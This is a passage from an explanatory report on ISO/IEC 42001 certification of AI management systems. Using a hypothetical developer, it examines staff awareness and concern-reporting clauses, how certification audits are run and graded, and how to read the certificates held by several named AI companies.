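- their own contribution to making the management system effective, including the benefits of improved AI performance
- the implications of not conforming with the system's requirements.

"Under the organisation's control" includes contractors. Tarnbrook's new tester has to know the policy, and so does an agency worker who answers customers' questions for a month. It is less clear whether the phrase covers people who label data at another company, under that company's managers. Tarnbrook would more naturally deal with them through clause 8.1, which requires it to control relevant services from outside suppliers.

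The certificate covers only the product group, so clause 7.3 does not apply to the researchers who train and test Tarnbrook's models, even though they are likely to be the first to see an alarming result.

Clause 7.3 requires people to be aware and does not mention training. If everyone at Tarnbrook had completed a course on the AI policy but few could describe it, the auditor would have grounds for a nonconformity. A small firm whose staff had learned the policy through conversation could conform without any course. The clause does not require records either, so the auditor has to check awareness mainly by talking to people.

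Employees do not have to recite the policy. A support worker at Tarnbrook could cover the first two items by saying that the company has promised to keep customers in control of the assistant, and that reporting unexpected actions helps engineers keep that promise. The third item is more ambiguous, because "implications" could mean harm to customers or consequences for the employee. Someone who answers "I'd get a warning" has arguably met the requirement, but may not know why the rule exists.

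### What clause 7.3 leaves out

Clause 7.3 mentions the benefits of improved AI performance but not the harm AI could cause. Staff do not have to know the main hazards of the systems they work on, what went wrong in earlier incidents, when to stop work, or how to object to a decision.

The workplace-safety standard, ISO 45001, contains all of these except a general right to object. As Auditor Training Online explains, its clause 7.3 requires workers to be aware of relevant incidents, the results of investigations, hazards, risks and the actions decided on. Workers must also know that they can leave a situation they believe poses an imminent and serious danger to their life or health, and how the organisation will protect them from undue consequences if they do.

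The comparison is imperfect because a worker who leaves an unsafe scaffold is protecting their own life and can often see the danger, while an engineer who refuses to release a model is usually acting on behalf of strangers, and colleagues may reasonably interpret the same test results differently. A right to stop work would therefore need more careful limits at an AI developer. But these differences do not explain why staff need not know about hazards and past incidents, since that knowledge would help them decide whether an odd result needs further checking.

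Other clauses partly make up for this omission. An organisation can require testers to know about hazards, as Tarnbrook does in its competence table. Clause 6.1.3 also requires the organisation to communicate its necessary controls internally, so if one of these allows Tarnbrook's support lead to switch off a feature, Tarnbrook must tell staff about it. The omission therefore matters most for staff whose jobs may not appear in the competence table, such as salespeople, who could promise a customer a use that the testers never examined.

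### Evidence of awareness

An organisation can offer several kinds of evidence that its people are aware, and the evidence may conflict. Suppose an auditor at Tarnbrook finds the following.

| Evidence | Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Completion records | 149 of 150 employees and all 12 contractors finished the yearly course | Nearly everyone had access to the material |
| Quiz | The average score was 94%, with unlimited attempts | Most people could choose the right answers shortly after reading them |
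| Interviews | Seven of ten people described a commitment in the AI policy and how their work affects it | These seven remember the policy months later and can apply it to their own jobs |
| Observed behaviour | Customers complained nine times that the assistant had changed the wrong file. Support staff had passed four of these complaints to the AI risk lead, as the course had taught | Staff followed the instruction in fewer than half of the cases |

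The first two findings are weak evidence of what people know on an ordinary working day, though they would look good in a report to management. Completion records are still useful for finding people the company missed. If the twelve contractors had been absent from the records, the auditor would have known whom to interview first.

Tarnbrook could improve its quiz by allowing a single attempt, three months after the course, and describing a situation instead of asking for a definition. For example, the quiz could describe a customer reporting that the assistant sent a draft contract to the wrong person, where nobody has complained and the recipient has deleted it. Asking staff what they would do next would test whether they can apply the policy to their work.

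Auditors can ask follow-up questions in interviews, though managers can prepare staff for them. Clark (2026), in *Most Common ISO 42001 Gaps (And How to Close Them)*, advises companies to rehearse with three to five employees before the audit. Clark suggests asking them "What is our AI policy?" and what they would do if they suspected that an AI system was producing biased outputs. A rehearsal may well reveal gaps that the company can close, but it also makes fluent answers to these two questions less convincing. A question about the last time the assistant did something unexpected is harder to prepare for, and the auditor can compare the answer with the records.

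Behaviour is the best evidence of what staff do in practice, but poor evidence of why they do it. The support staff who kept five complaints to themselves may have forgotten the instruction, or they may have remembered it and feared that a report would delay a launch. Only forgetting would be a failure of awareness under clause 7.3. If Tarnbrook's own procedure requires reporting, the auditor could record a nonconformity against the procedure in either case, but training would not solve the problem if staff feared delaying a launch.

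The auditor can compare the number of reports with the number of complaints. Without that comparison, four reports in half a year could mean either that problems were rare or that people did not report them.

### Failures that practitioners describe

Clark, a consultant who prepares companies for certification, gives the most specific published account of failures under these clauses. The gap Clark sees most often is that a company has training records but cannot show that the training made anyone competent. Clark also describes staff who cannot explain the AI policy or their own role, and expects auditors to find both problems by asking questions. Clark treats incomplete competence records as a minor nonconformity, which does not prevent certification if the company has a plan to correct them.

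In *ISO 42001 Clause 7.3* (Clark, 2026), the same consultant argues that most certification efforts focus on technical controls, such as risk registers, and that many companies underestimate how much depends on the awareness of everyone involved, including non-technical staff. For example, a human resources manager might act on an AI system's scores for job candidates without knowing what the AI policy requires. Clark sells help with these problems and gives no count of audit findings, so the articles are better evidence that such failures happen than of how often they happen.

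The certification body DQS lists broader difficulties: unclear responsibilities, a poor overview of the AI already in use, complex risk assessments and the need for cultural change. It also observes that many companies know far less about their own use of AI than they think. This affects competence directly, because a company cannot determine what skills people need to work with a system it does not know it is using.

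Jones (2026), in *Auditing ISO 42001*, a consultant's comparison with the information security standard ISO 27001, finds clause 7 very similar in both. A company that already holds the older certificate can reuse its training process and its table of skills, but the existing content may not be enough for AI work. Tarnbrook's contractor had four years of experience in network security, which would probably have satisfied an information security auditor, but still underestimated the model by nine tasks in the first trial.

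Auditors may also look less closely once a company has its certificate. Sigman (2025), of the certification body Schellman, writes in *ISO 42001* that auditors typically interview staff and observe processes during the main certification audit. The shorter audits in the following two years concentrate on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. They do not focus on clause 7, although a fast-growing developer's staff may change considerably in that time.

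### Reporting a concern

A competent tester who knows the policy may still need a way to raise a problem that a manager has dismissed. Control A.3.3 requires a process for reporting concerns at any point in an AI system's life, but it does not specify who receives a report, how quickly anyone must answer, or what happens to the person who made it.

The guidance in section B.3.3 recommends that people be able to report anonymously, that investigators have the powers to investigate, and that both groups be protected from reprisals. It also recommends that the organisation promote the reporting process to employees and contractors, pass reports to management in good time and respond within an appropriate period. The organisation may use an existing reporting channel.

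The section also refers to ISO 37002, a guide to managing whistleblowing. ISO (2021) based the guide on trust, impartiality and protection, and intended it to help organisations prevent harmful treatment of people who report wrongdoing. ISO 37002 is guidance too, so the reference adds no requirement.

Some descriptions of the standard blur this distinction. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, writes that the standard "demands that both anonymity and privacy protections are engineered in". An employee who believed this might assume that any certified company offers an anonymous channel. The employee would have to check the company's own procedure to find out whether it does.

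According to a self-assessment guide from BSI, ISO 45001 requires top management to protect workers from reprisals when they report incidents, hazards and risks. Tarnbrook's top management has no equivalent duty under clause 5.1 of ISO/IEC 42001.

An organisation can also exclude control A.3.3 if it justifies the exclusion in its statement of applicability. Under clause 6.1.3, the justification can be that its risk assessment did not show the control to be necessary, or that no external requirement calls for the control. A sole trader who uses AI to edit photographs could easily argue this, but the argument would be far less plausible from a company with 150 people working on an AI assistant.

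Auditors check that a company has good reasons for each control it leaves out, according to BARR Advisory's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* (2025). Manimbo and Sigman (2026), in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, write that most of the controls should apply to any organisation, though to differing extents. A developer is therefore more likely to adopt the control in a minimal form than to exclude it. Jones expects auditors to ask whether the company has considered the guidance in Annex B, but a company that considered anonymity and decided against it would still conform.

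Suppose Tarnbrook's process is an online form that requires a name and goes to the head of product. The company has told everyone about it, and the head of product answers within a week. An auditor would struggle to find a nonconformity here. The contractor could use the form to report a broken test tool without much worry. But if the concern is that the head of product ignored a test result to keep a launch date, the complaint goes to the person it is about, who can also end the contract.

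Following section B.3.3 would help, since Tarnbrook would then offer confidentiality or anonymity and give someone else the power to investigate. But only two people test for this capability, so the head of product could probably guess who wrote an anonymous report. The guidance also recommends escalation "to management" and does not mention the board, so it would be up to Tarnbrook to let staff take a concern about its top management to someone outside the product group.

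## How the certification audit is carried out

A certification body that audits Tarnbrook's product group must meet two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for auditing and certifying any management system. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds rules for AI, mainly on what auditors must know, conflicts of interest and the length of the audit. NABCB, the Indian accreditation body, sets out the requirements of both standards clause by clause in its form for checking certification bodies, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

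Certification runs in cycles of three years. Tarnbrook's first cycle might look like this.

| Step | What happens | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Tarnbrook describes the group and the scope it wants | September 2026 |
| Stage 1 | Auditors read the documents and judge whether the group is ready | 7–8 December 2026 |
| Stage 2 | Auditors check whether the system works in practice | 8–12 February 2027 |
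| Decision | The certification body grants or refuses the certificate | 22 March 2027 |
| Surveillance | Auditors check part of the system | By 22 March 2028, and again in 2029 |
| Recertification | Auditors check the whole system again | Before the certificate expires in March 2030 |

### The application

The applicant states the scope it wants, its sites and processes, and any outsourced work that affects conformity. It must also disclose whether a consultant helped with the management system, and which one. The certification body then checks whether it has suitable auditors and enough time. It may decline the application, but must give its reasons.

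Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certification body must also ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If the client depends on a service partly outside the scope, the client's risk assessment must cover that dependence. Tarnbrook's research division supplies the models but is outside the scope. The auditors would therefore check whether the product group has assessed the risk of receiving a poorly tested model, but would not audit the researchers. A stricter certification body might decide that training and testing the models are significant processes and reject the scope.

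Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client has confidential material, such as source code or raw data, that it cannot show the auditors. If the auditors cannot do their work without that material, the audit cannot take place until the two sides agree on access. Frontier developers guard unpublished test results closely, so this discussion could determine how much the auditors see.

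### Who the auditors are

ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have at least four years of full-time work experience in IT or data protection and at least one year of work related to AI. Each auditor also needs 24 hours of relevant training, plus recent supervised practice of at least ten audit days or three management system audits. The team as a whole must know all 38 controls, understand machine learning, and be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system.

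The team leader normally needs experience from at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had this experience when the standard came out in July 2025, so three information security management audits can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication.

One year of work related to AI could mean a year spent on product recommendations for an online shop. An auditor with that background could establish whether Tarnbrook followed its test plan, but might not notice that a reassuring score resulted from a time limit cutting the model off. The certification body can bring in a technical expert, who advises the team but is not allowed to act as an auditor. It must also define what the team needs to know about the client's technical area. ISO/IEC's examples of these areas are broad. One is natural language processing, and someone could know that field well without having tested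 a model for dangerous capabilities.

To avoid conflicts of interest, a certification body may not advise its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. Its auditors may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars anyone who has advised a client from auditing it, and recognises a gap of at least two years as a safeguard.

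A certification body may run a readiness check before the audit, but only to settle the scope and see whether the client is ready. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025), an article by a manager at the certification body Schellman, describes such checks as a way to find gaps early. In practice, it is hard to point out a gap without also giving advice. For example, if Tarnbrook learns that nobody reports to top management on how the system performs, it can easily infer that it should assign someone to do so.

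### How much time they have

Audit time depends largely on how many people in the scope work on AI and on the organisation's role. The annex on audit time in ISO/IEC 42006 is labelled normative in the published edition, so certification bodies have to use it. Sensiba, a firm that offers help with planning these audits, publishes a table of auditor-days (one day's work by one auditor) that it attributes to the standard. These are some of its figures.

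| People working on AI | Producer | Developer or provider | User | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 17.5 |

Sensiba describes a producer as responsible for the full life cycle of an AI product. Tarnbrook's group has 150 employees and 12 contractors. If they all work full-time on AI, and the group both provides and uses the assistant, the last figure in the table applies.

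At eight hours a day, 17.5 auditor-days come to 140 hours. Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 contain 32 subclauses at the lowest level of numbering, such as 5.1 and 9.3.2, and Annex A has 38 controls. If the auditors spread their time evenly over these 70 items, they would have two hours for each.

Those two hours probably include some reporting, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires the total to cover the audit report and discussions within the team. It is less clear whether they include planning. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 3* (2016), a set of slides from an accreditation body, defines audit time as the time needed to plan and carry out the audit. However, ISO/IEC 42006 states that the times in its annex relate to work on site, which suggests that some planning may be additional. Travel does not count, and the certification body must add time if it needs to evaluate how the client corrected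 a nonconformity. If planning, discussion and reporting took up a fifth of the 140 hours, the auditors would have 96 minutes per item.

Auditors do not divide their time evenly among the clauses, and one interview with the head of product can provide evidence on several of them. In two hours, an auditor could read the minutes of a management review and compare them with a few other records, but could not reconstruct how the group reached every release decision in the past year.

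Larger organisations also get less audit time per person. A firm with ten people in several roles gets 52 hours, or more than five hours per person, while Tarnbrook gets about 52 minutes per person.

### The internal audit that comes first

Clause 9.2 requires the organisation to audit itself at planned intervals. The internal audit must determine whether the management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 and to the organisation's own requirements, and whether the organisation has put the system into practice and maintained it. The organisation must plan these audits according to the importance of each process and the results of earlier audits, report the results to the relevant managers and keep records.

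The clause does not require the first internal audit to cover everything before certification, but certification bodies do. For example, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a note from the certification body LRQA to its clients, states that stage 2 will confirm at least one internal audit and one management review covering the scope. If Tarnbrook's internal auditor had examined test records but never interviewed the head of product, the audit would have left out leadership, and the external auditor should ask why.

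The internal audit should come before the management review, because top management must consider its results in that review. At Tarnbrook, the internal auditor found that teams had released updates before finishing the tests, and the executives discussed this at their review on 12 October. The external auditors can now check whether the internal auditor found real problems and whether management responded.

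An internal auditor has some advantages over an outsider, such as knowing which meetings matter and being able to return next week with another question. But at Tarnbrook the auditor works for the executives whose leadership they have to assess. A company can hire an outside firm for the internal audit, as long as that firm is not the certification body.

### Stage 1: documents and readiness

In stage 1, the auditors review the documents, check that the client understands the standard, and gather what they need to plan stage 2. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9*, they also evaluate whether the client is planning and carrying out internal audits and management reviews. LRQA's auditors meet top management at this stage to discuss the business's strategy and what it expects from the management system. LRQA usually allows two days for the visit.

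The auditors report any "areas of concern" that could become nonconformities in stage 2. Tarnbrook's weak role table, for example, didn't list who reports to top management on the system's performance. The auditors would point this out in December, and Tarnbrook could assign the job before February.

Tamura puts the usual gap between the stages at four to twelve weeks. If it exceeds six months, the auditors may have to repeat stage 1.

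This gives the client a fair chance to correct mistakes, but some of the documents examined in stage 2 will be only a few weeks old. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to tell the client what further types of records the auditors may want to examine. A person who became responsible for reporting in January will have produced at most one report by 8 February. The auditors should check the appointment date and ask who did the job before.

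### Stage 2: how auditors test leadership

In stage 2, the auditors evaluate whether the client has put the system into practice and whether it is effective. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires them to confirm that the client follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They gather evidence by interviewing people, watching them work and reading records.

Certification auditors can get advice on judging leadership from ISO 19011, the auditing guidelines that ISO revised in May 2026, although ISO wrote them mainly for internal audits and audits of suppliers. The draft of the new edition advises auditors to find out how far top management takes part in decisions about the management system. ISO also wants auditors to look at leadership among less senior managers, who may be the ones telling engineers to skip a test.

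The next table shows how an auditor might do this at Tarnbrook.

| Question | Who answers | What the auditor compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Which risk from the assistant concerns you most, and what have you spent on it? | Head of product | The group's budget, hiring records and risk register |
| When did a test result last change one of your plans? | Each deputy, separately | Minutes, and old and new versions of the launch calendar |
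| Has anyone refused a model from the research division? | Engineering deputy and a tester | The log of models received and their test reports |
| What happened when you last asked for more time? | Testers and engineers | Emails, test dates and release dates |
| What did you do the last time the assistant changed the wrong file? | Support staff | Customers' complaints and reports to the AI risk lead |

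All of these questions ask about a particular event. "Is safety a priority?" would invite a prepared answer that no record could contradict.

Comparing a record with others can change what the auditor concludes from it. The minutes of Tarnbrook's management review show the head of product moving a launch from 1 December to 19 January so that the AI risk lead could check a new assessment. On their own, the minutes are good evidence of commitment. But suppose the auditor finds an email of 9 October in which the research division warned that the new model would not arrive until 14 December. The head of product would have known, three days before the review, that a launch on 1 December was impossible. The group would then have given up nothing by delaying, and the decision would be weak evidence of how its executives weigh safety against speed.

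The auditor would still have trouble recording this as a nonconformity, because Tarnbrook could have conformed without a delay. The auditor could question the accuracy of the minutes, which listed the model as expected in November, and look for a decision that did require the group to give something up.

Staff may also hold back in interviews. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a guide appointed by the client accompanies each auditor unless the team leader and the client agree otherwise, and the guide may witness the audit on the client's behalf. An engineer might have to describe pressure from the head of product while a colleague from the compliance team listens. The rules forbid guides from interfering, but their presence can still affect an answer. The team leader can ask to hold some interviews without a guide.

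Auditors' methods also vary. Sepeng, Lourens and colleagues (2024) interviewed managers at three certification bodies in South Africa for *Certification bodies' interpretation and application of the ISO 19011 audit process guidelines*. The bodies interpreted the guidelines differently and so had written different audit documents. The sample is tiny and the study concerned quality management, but leadership in AI is unlikely to be easier to audit consistently.

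### How many people to interview about awareness

Auditors cannot interview everyone, so they may miss staff who do not know the AI policy or their own part in the system. If a share *p* of the staff lack this awareness and the auditors interview *n* people at random, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 10% of staff are unaware, an auditor who interviews 20 people has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of missing all the unaware staff. If 3% are unaware, that chance rises to about 54%.

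| Share of staff who are unaware | Chance that 20 interviews miss them all | Interviews needed for a 95% chance of reaching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 3% | 54% | 99 |

These figures apply to a large organisation. At Tarnbrook, which has 162 people, the chance of missing every unaware person is slightly lower because the auditor would not interview anyone twice. It is 11% if 16 people are unaware and 51% if 5 are. All these figures also depend on the auditor recognising an unaware person, which may not happen if that person has rehearsed.

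Twenty random interviews are therefore a reasonable way to detect a widespread problem, but they can easily miss a small one. That would be acceptable for many requirements, but a small gap in awareness could do a lot of harm if the unaware 3% are the people who approve releases at weekends.

The calculation no longer works if the client chooses whom the auditor meets. This can easily happen, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows guides to arrange contacts and times for interviews. If Tarnbrook knew which people were unaware and kept them away, the auditor would miss them however many interviews there were. Even an honest client can produce a misleading result, because managers tend to suggest people who are confident and available. If this cuts the share of unaware people among those the auditor meets from 10% to 5%, the chance of missing them all in 20 interviews rises from 12% to 36%.

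An auditor can prevent this by choosing names from a full list of employees and contractors, preferably on the day. Auditors often choose by judgement rather than at random, and ISO accepts both methods. An experienced auditor might go straight to new contractors and the weekend support team, where gaps are more likely, and find a problem faster than with a random sample. But ISO acknowledges that nobody can then calculate how uncertain the result is. If eight out of ten hand-picked people know the policy, the auditor can't conclude that about 80% of the staff do.

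### Grading what the auditors find

The auditors must record each nonconformity against a specific requirement and describe the evidence for it. They may not suggest its cause or how to fix it, and they may not call it an opportunity for improvement instead.

A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. Several minor nonconformities concerning the same requirement can together count as major if they show that the system as a whole has failed. LRQA also treats the absence of a whole element of the system as major.

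| Finding at Tarnbrook | Likely grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One product manager's competence record is missing, but the manager's risk assessments are sound | Minor | It has not affected the system's results |
| Support staff passed on four of nine complaints, although the procedure requires all nine | Minor or major | Major if the group depends on these reports to discover that the assistant is changing the wrong files |
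| Teams still release updates before finishing the tests, months after internal audit reported it | Major | The failure is repeated, and the group's correction did not work |
| Top management has never held a review | Major | A required part of the system does not exist |

The second finding is hard to grade because its seriousness depends on the results Tarnbrook intends to achieve. If one of Tarnbrook's objectives is to detect every wrongly changed file within a day, missing five complaints is serious. If the objective is vaguer, such as "support responsible use", it is easier to argue that missing them is minor.

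Tarnbrook can dispute a finding. The team leader must try to resolve the disagreement and, if that fails, record it and refer it to the certification body.

### The certification decision

The auditors recommend whether to grant the certificate, but someone else at the certification body has to decide. Before granting a first certificate, the certification body must verify that the client has corrected every major nonconformity. If it cannot verify this within six months of the last day of stage 2 (by 12 August 2027 for Tarnbrook), it has to repeat stage 2.

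For a minor nonconformity, the certification body only has to accept the client's plan for correcting it. If the auditors graded the support staff's failure to pass on complaints as minor, and the certification body accepted Tarnbrook's plan, Tarnbrook could receive its certificate on 22 March while the failure continued.

A separate decision-maker protects against an auditor who has become too friendly with the client or has drawn a conclusion that the evidence does not support. This person can ask the auditors for more information but otherwise works from their report. If the audit team never interviewed the weekend staff, the decision-maker may have no reason to suspect a problem there.

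### Surveillance and recertification

The certification body must conduct a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year, except in the year of recertification. The first is due within 12 months of the certification decision. Some bodies visit more often, and LRQA normally does so every six months. Tamura estimates that surveillance takes a third of the time of the initial audit, which for Tarnbrook would be a little under six auditor-days.

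Every surveillance audit must cover internal audits and the management review, earlier nonconformities, complaints, progress towards objectives and any changes. The auditors therefore see some evidence about top management each year. Competence and awareness are not on the list, which helps explain why these audits do not focus on clause 7.

Tarnbrook's assistant may change several times between visits. The client must tell the certification body without delay about changes that could affect whether its management system still conforms, such as the departure of key managers. The certification body can also visit at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint or a change. Both arrangements depend on someone telling the certification body what has happened.

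If LRQA finds a major nonconformity during surveillance, it normally returns within three months and treats this as the first step towards suspending the certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires suspension if, for example, the client seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses an audit. A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid. If the client does not solve the problem in the time allowed, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

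Recertification covers the whole system again, including its performance over the three years. The client has to correct any major nonconformity before the old certificate expires. If the client misses that date, the certificate lapses, but the certification body can restore it within six months once the remaining work is complete.

### What the auditors do not examine

The auditors check Tarnbrook's test records but do not have to repeat the tests. Bright Defense's *How Can Companies Prepare For ISO 42001 Audits?* warns that certification does not show that a model is completely safe, unbiased or free of errors. In LRQA's note, "functional testing" refers to testing parts of the management system, such as controls, committees and complaint handling.

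The auditors check whether the management system can ensure that the company meets its legal requirements. ISO/IEC 17021-1 states in a note that this is not a check on whether the company obeys the law. A company could have a sensible process for following new laws and still break one.

Auditors have a little more room to question decisions about risk. ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to ensure that the client has identified the necessary controls from its risk assessment. Under ISO's draft guidelines, they should use professional judgement when they examine how much risk an organisation accepts. If Tarnbrook never considered the consequences of the assistant deleting a hospital's patient records in its assessment, an auditor could record a nonconformity, because clause 6.1.2 requires the group to assess consequences for individuals.

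Suppose instead that the group considered this and decided to accept one wrong deletion per 1,000 tasks. Its tests found two in 5,000, and the right manager accepted the remaining risk. An auditor who believes a hospital needs a limit of one in 10,000 can raise the matter with management, but cannot record a nonconformity because the group has not breached a requirement.

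## Reading a certificate and checking what it covers

Suppose Tarnbrook receives its certificate on 22 March 2027. In October, a hospital considering the assistant asks how Tarnbrook manages AI risk, and Tarnbrook emails it the certificate, a one-page PDF. ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 specify what the certificate must include, and NABCB reproduces both lists.

| Entry on Tarnbrook's certificate | What the hospital should check |
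|---|---|
| The certification body's name, address and mark, with an accreditation symbol | Whether the accreditation body has accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001, and not only for another standard |
| Tarnbrook Ltd | Whether this is the legal entity that would sign the contract |
| Scope: "Provision and support of Tarnbrook Assistant for business customers" | Whether the scope includes the product and the activities the hospital would depend on |
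| One office address | Whether the people who do that work are based there |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Whether this is the current edition |
| Statement of applicability, version 3 | Whether Tarnbrook can supply that version |
| Certificate number, valid from 22 March 2027 to 21 March 2030 | Whether the certification body confirms the number and has not suspended the certificate |

### Checks that need no help from the company

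A certification body may print the accreditation body's symbol on a certificate but does not have to. If the symbol is missing, the hospital should ask why. If it is there, the hospital should still look up the certification body, because anyone can copy an image.

The date of accreditation matters too. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reports that the UK's accreditation service accredited its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, BSI, in January 2026. A 2025 certificate bearing that service's symbol would need an explanation, because it would predate the first accreditation.

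A PDF of a certificate doesn't show whether the certification body has since suspended it. Certification bodies must therefore tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid, and give the client's name, standard, scope, city and country. They may limit access to this information only in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons. Some also publish it. For example, Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* lets anyone search by company, certificate number or standard.

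The company name at the top can make the certificate seem to cover more than it does. Only 5% of Tarnbrook Ltd's employees are in scope, and "provision and support" excludes the research division's work on the models. The scope also determines who counts as top management, so the hospital can use it to see whose leadership the auditors assessed.

Some scope statements contain only a product name, which leaves unclear whether the certificate covers building the product, running it for customers or both. The rules forbid a misleading or ambiguous scope, so a reader who cannot tell which activities are covered has good reason to ask the certification body.

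A company that advertises itself as "certified since 2025" could have spent several months without a certificate. If a certificate lapses and the company later regains it, the certification body may keep the original date on the new certificate, provided that the certificate also shows when the last cycle expired and when the current one began.

### What to ask the company for

The certificate does not show which controls Tarnbrook left out or what the auditors found wrong, including any minor failure that Tarnbrook has not yet corrected.

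The certification body cannot tell the hospital, so the hospital must ask Tarnbrook. The body must keep what it learns in an audit confidential, except for information that the client has made public or that the body has told the client it will publish.

| Information | Who can usually get it | What the hospital might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of applicability | Customers, if the company agrees | Tarnbrook excluded the control on reporting concerns, and why |
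| Audit report | Customers, if the company agrees | The auditors interviewed nobody from the weekend support team |
| Open nonconformities | Rarely anyone outside the company | Tarnbrook is four months late in correcting a failure |
| Date and result of the last surveillance audit | Customers who ask | The auditors have not returned since the first audit |

Companies differ in how much they release. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* directs readers to both the certificate and the audit report on its Service Trust Portal. If Tarnbrook considers its report too sensitive to share, the hospital could ask for only the number of nonconformities and, for each one, the clause it concerns, its grade and the date Tarnbrook corrected it. Tarnbrook would find it hard to argue that this list gives away trade secrets.

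### Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system. It also named Schellman's accreditation body, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), so a reader can check the accreditation. But Anthropic did not specify which products, sites or activities the certificate covers. The scope statement is on the certificate, which Anthropic offers through its Trust Center. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms which company was certified and to which standard, but it also lacks a scope statement.

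Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API (the service through which other companies' software uses its models). The article refers users of Anthropic's consumer products to a different article. This suggests that the certificate's scope centers on commercial services, though a help article is weak evidence of what a certificate covers.

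Anthropic's public descriptions don't specify whether the scope includes training new models or Anthropic staff's own use of Claude. A scope worded as "development of Claude models" would include training, but "provision of the Claude API" would probably exclude it. If the scope covers only provision, then, as at Tarnbrook, the audit would not cover the people who first see a dangerous capability.

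In its announcement, Anthropic describes certification as independent validation of a framework that includes "rigorous testing and monitoring". Schellman could confirm that Anthropic has a testing process and follows it. But ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a level of rigour, so "rigorous" is Anthropic's own judgement.

Anthropic adds that the certification builds on its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public commitments on managing the risks of more capable models. In another document, Anthropic describes its certifications as independent validation of its "risk frameworks". Anthropic does not claim in either place that Schellman assessed the Responsible Scaling Policy, though a reader could easily conclude that it did. An auditor might examine the policy if Anthropic has made it part of the management system, and the audit report would show whether the auditor did so.

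The announcement is also almost two years old. If Schellman issued the certificate shortly before it, the certificate should expire around January 2028, and Schellman should have done at least one surveillance audit by now. Someone relying on the certificate in December 2026 should ask for the result of the latest audit.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's web pages are inconsistent about whether it has a certificate. Its *Security & privacy* page has a badge that reads "ISO 42001 Certified". The text beside it describes a management system covering "consumer and business AI products and models", with OpenAI as their producer and provider. But *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, does not list ISO/IEC 42001 for any product. The introduction to the *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO standards but not this one.

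These omissions are only weak evidence that OpenAI has no certificate. The July list also leaves out PCI DSS, a security standard for handling card payments, although OpenAI claims on both of the other pages to comply with it. CEPA counts OpenAI among the companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

The wording of the claim is a better reason for caution. OpenAI writes that it "maintains" certifications for information security and privacy, but for AI it writes only that it "maintains" a management system. A company can maintain a management system without having it certified, so only the badge implies that this one is certified. OpenAI is probably certified, but its *Security & privacy* page does not give a certificate number, dates or the name of the certification body, and an outsider would need at least the name to confirm the claim.

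If the certificate matches OpenAI's description, its scope is unusually wide. It includes models as well as products, and it probably extends to training, because a producer is responsible for the whole life of an AI product. However, OpenAI does not describe itself as a user of AI in that description, so an auditor might exclude work in which its researchers use an unreleased model to write code or run experiments.

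### Other developers

Amazon's cloud business (in AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs*), IBM and Oracle report that Schellman certified them too, so its view of what a scope may leave out affects several of the largest AI suppliers. Their published scopes differ greatly.

| Company | Published scope |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |
| AWS | The services listed on its certificate |
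| IBM | The Granite family of models |
| Oracle | Five separate management systems, for cloud AI services, health, life sciences, business applications and NetSuite |
| Google | Parts of its AI operations, according to CEPA |

Microsoft's scope resembles Tarnbrook's, since both centre on an office assistant. Microsoft tells customers that they can use its certificate in their own compliance assessments but remain responsible for having an assessor evaluate how they have set up the product. A hospital would not become certified by buying Copilot.

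Oracle America, Inc. holds certification for all five of Oracle's systems. Each system could have its own top management and its own list of excluded controls. Knowing that Oracle is certified therefore helps a customer little unless they also know which system covers the product they are buying.

A company can describe its certification as if it applied to a product. In IBM's announcement, an executive calls Granite "the first open model family to meet that bar", but IBM can only have its system for developing and managing the models certified.

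Companies must agree not to imply that their certificate covers a product, or activities or sites outside its scope. If a company breaks this rule, the certification body must act, and can ask for a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publicise the breach or go to court. A customer who sees a misleading claim can therefore complain to the certification body as well as to the company.

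CEPA's list of certified companies does not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. CEPA does not present the list as complete, so their absence is not evidence that they lack certificates. A reader who receives a certificate from any of these developers can confirm it with the certification body named on it.

### What accredited certification is expected to achieve

ISO and IAF have published joint statements on what accredited certification should lead to. Their *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, written from the customer's perspective, states that, within the scope on its certificate, an organisation with a certified quality management system "consistently provides products" that meet its customers' requirements. IAF's broader *Expected outcomes for accredited certification to ISO management system standards* extends the approach to other standards, with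 ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 as examples.

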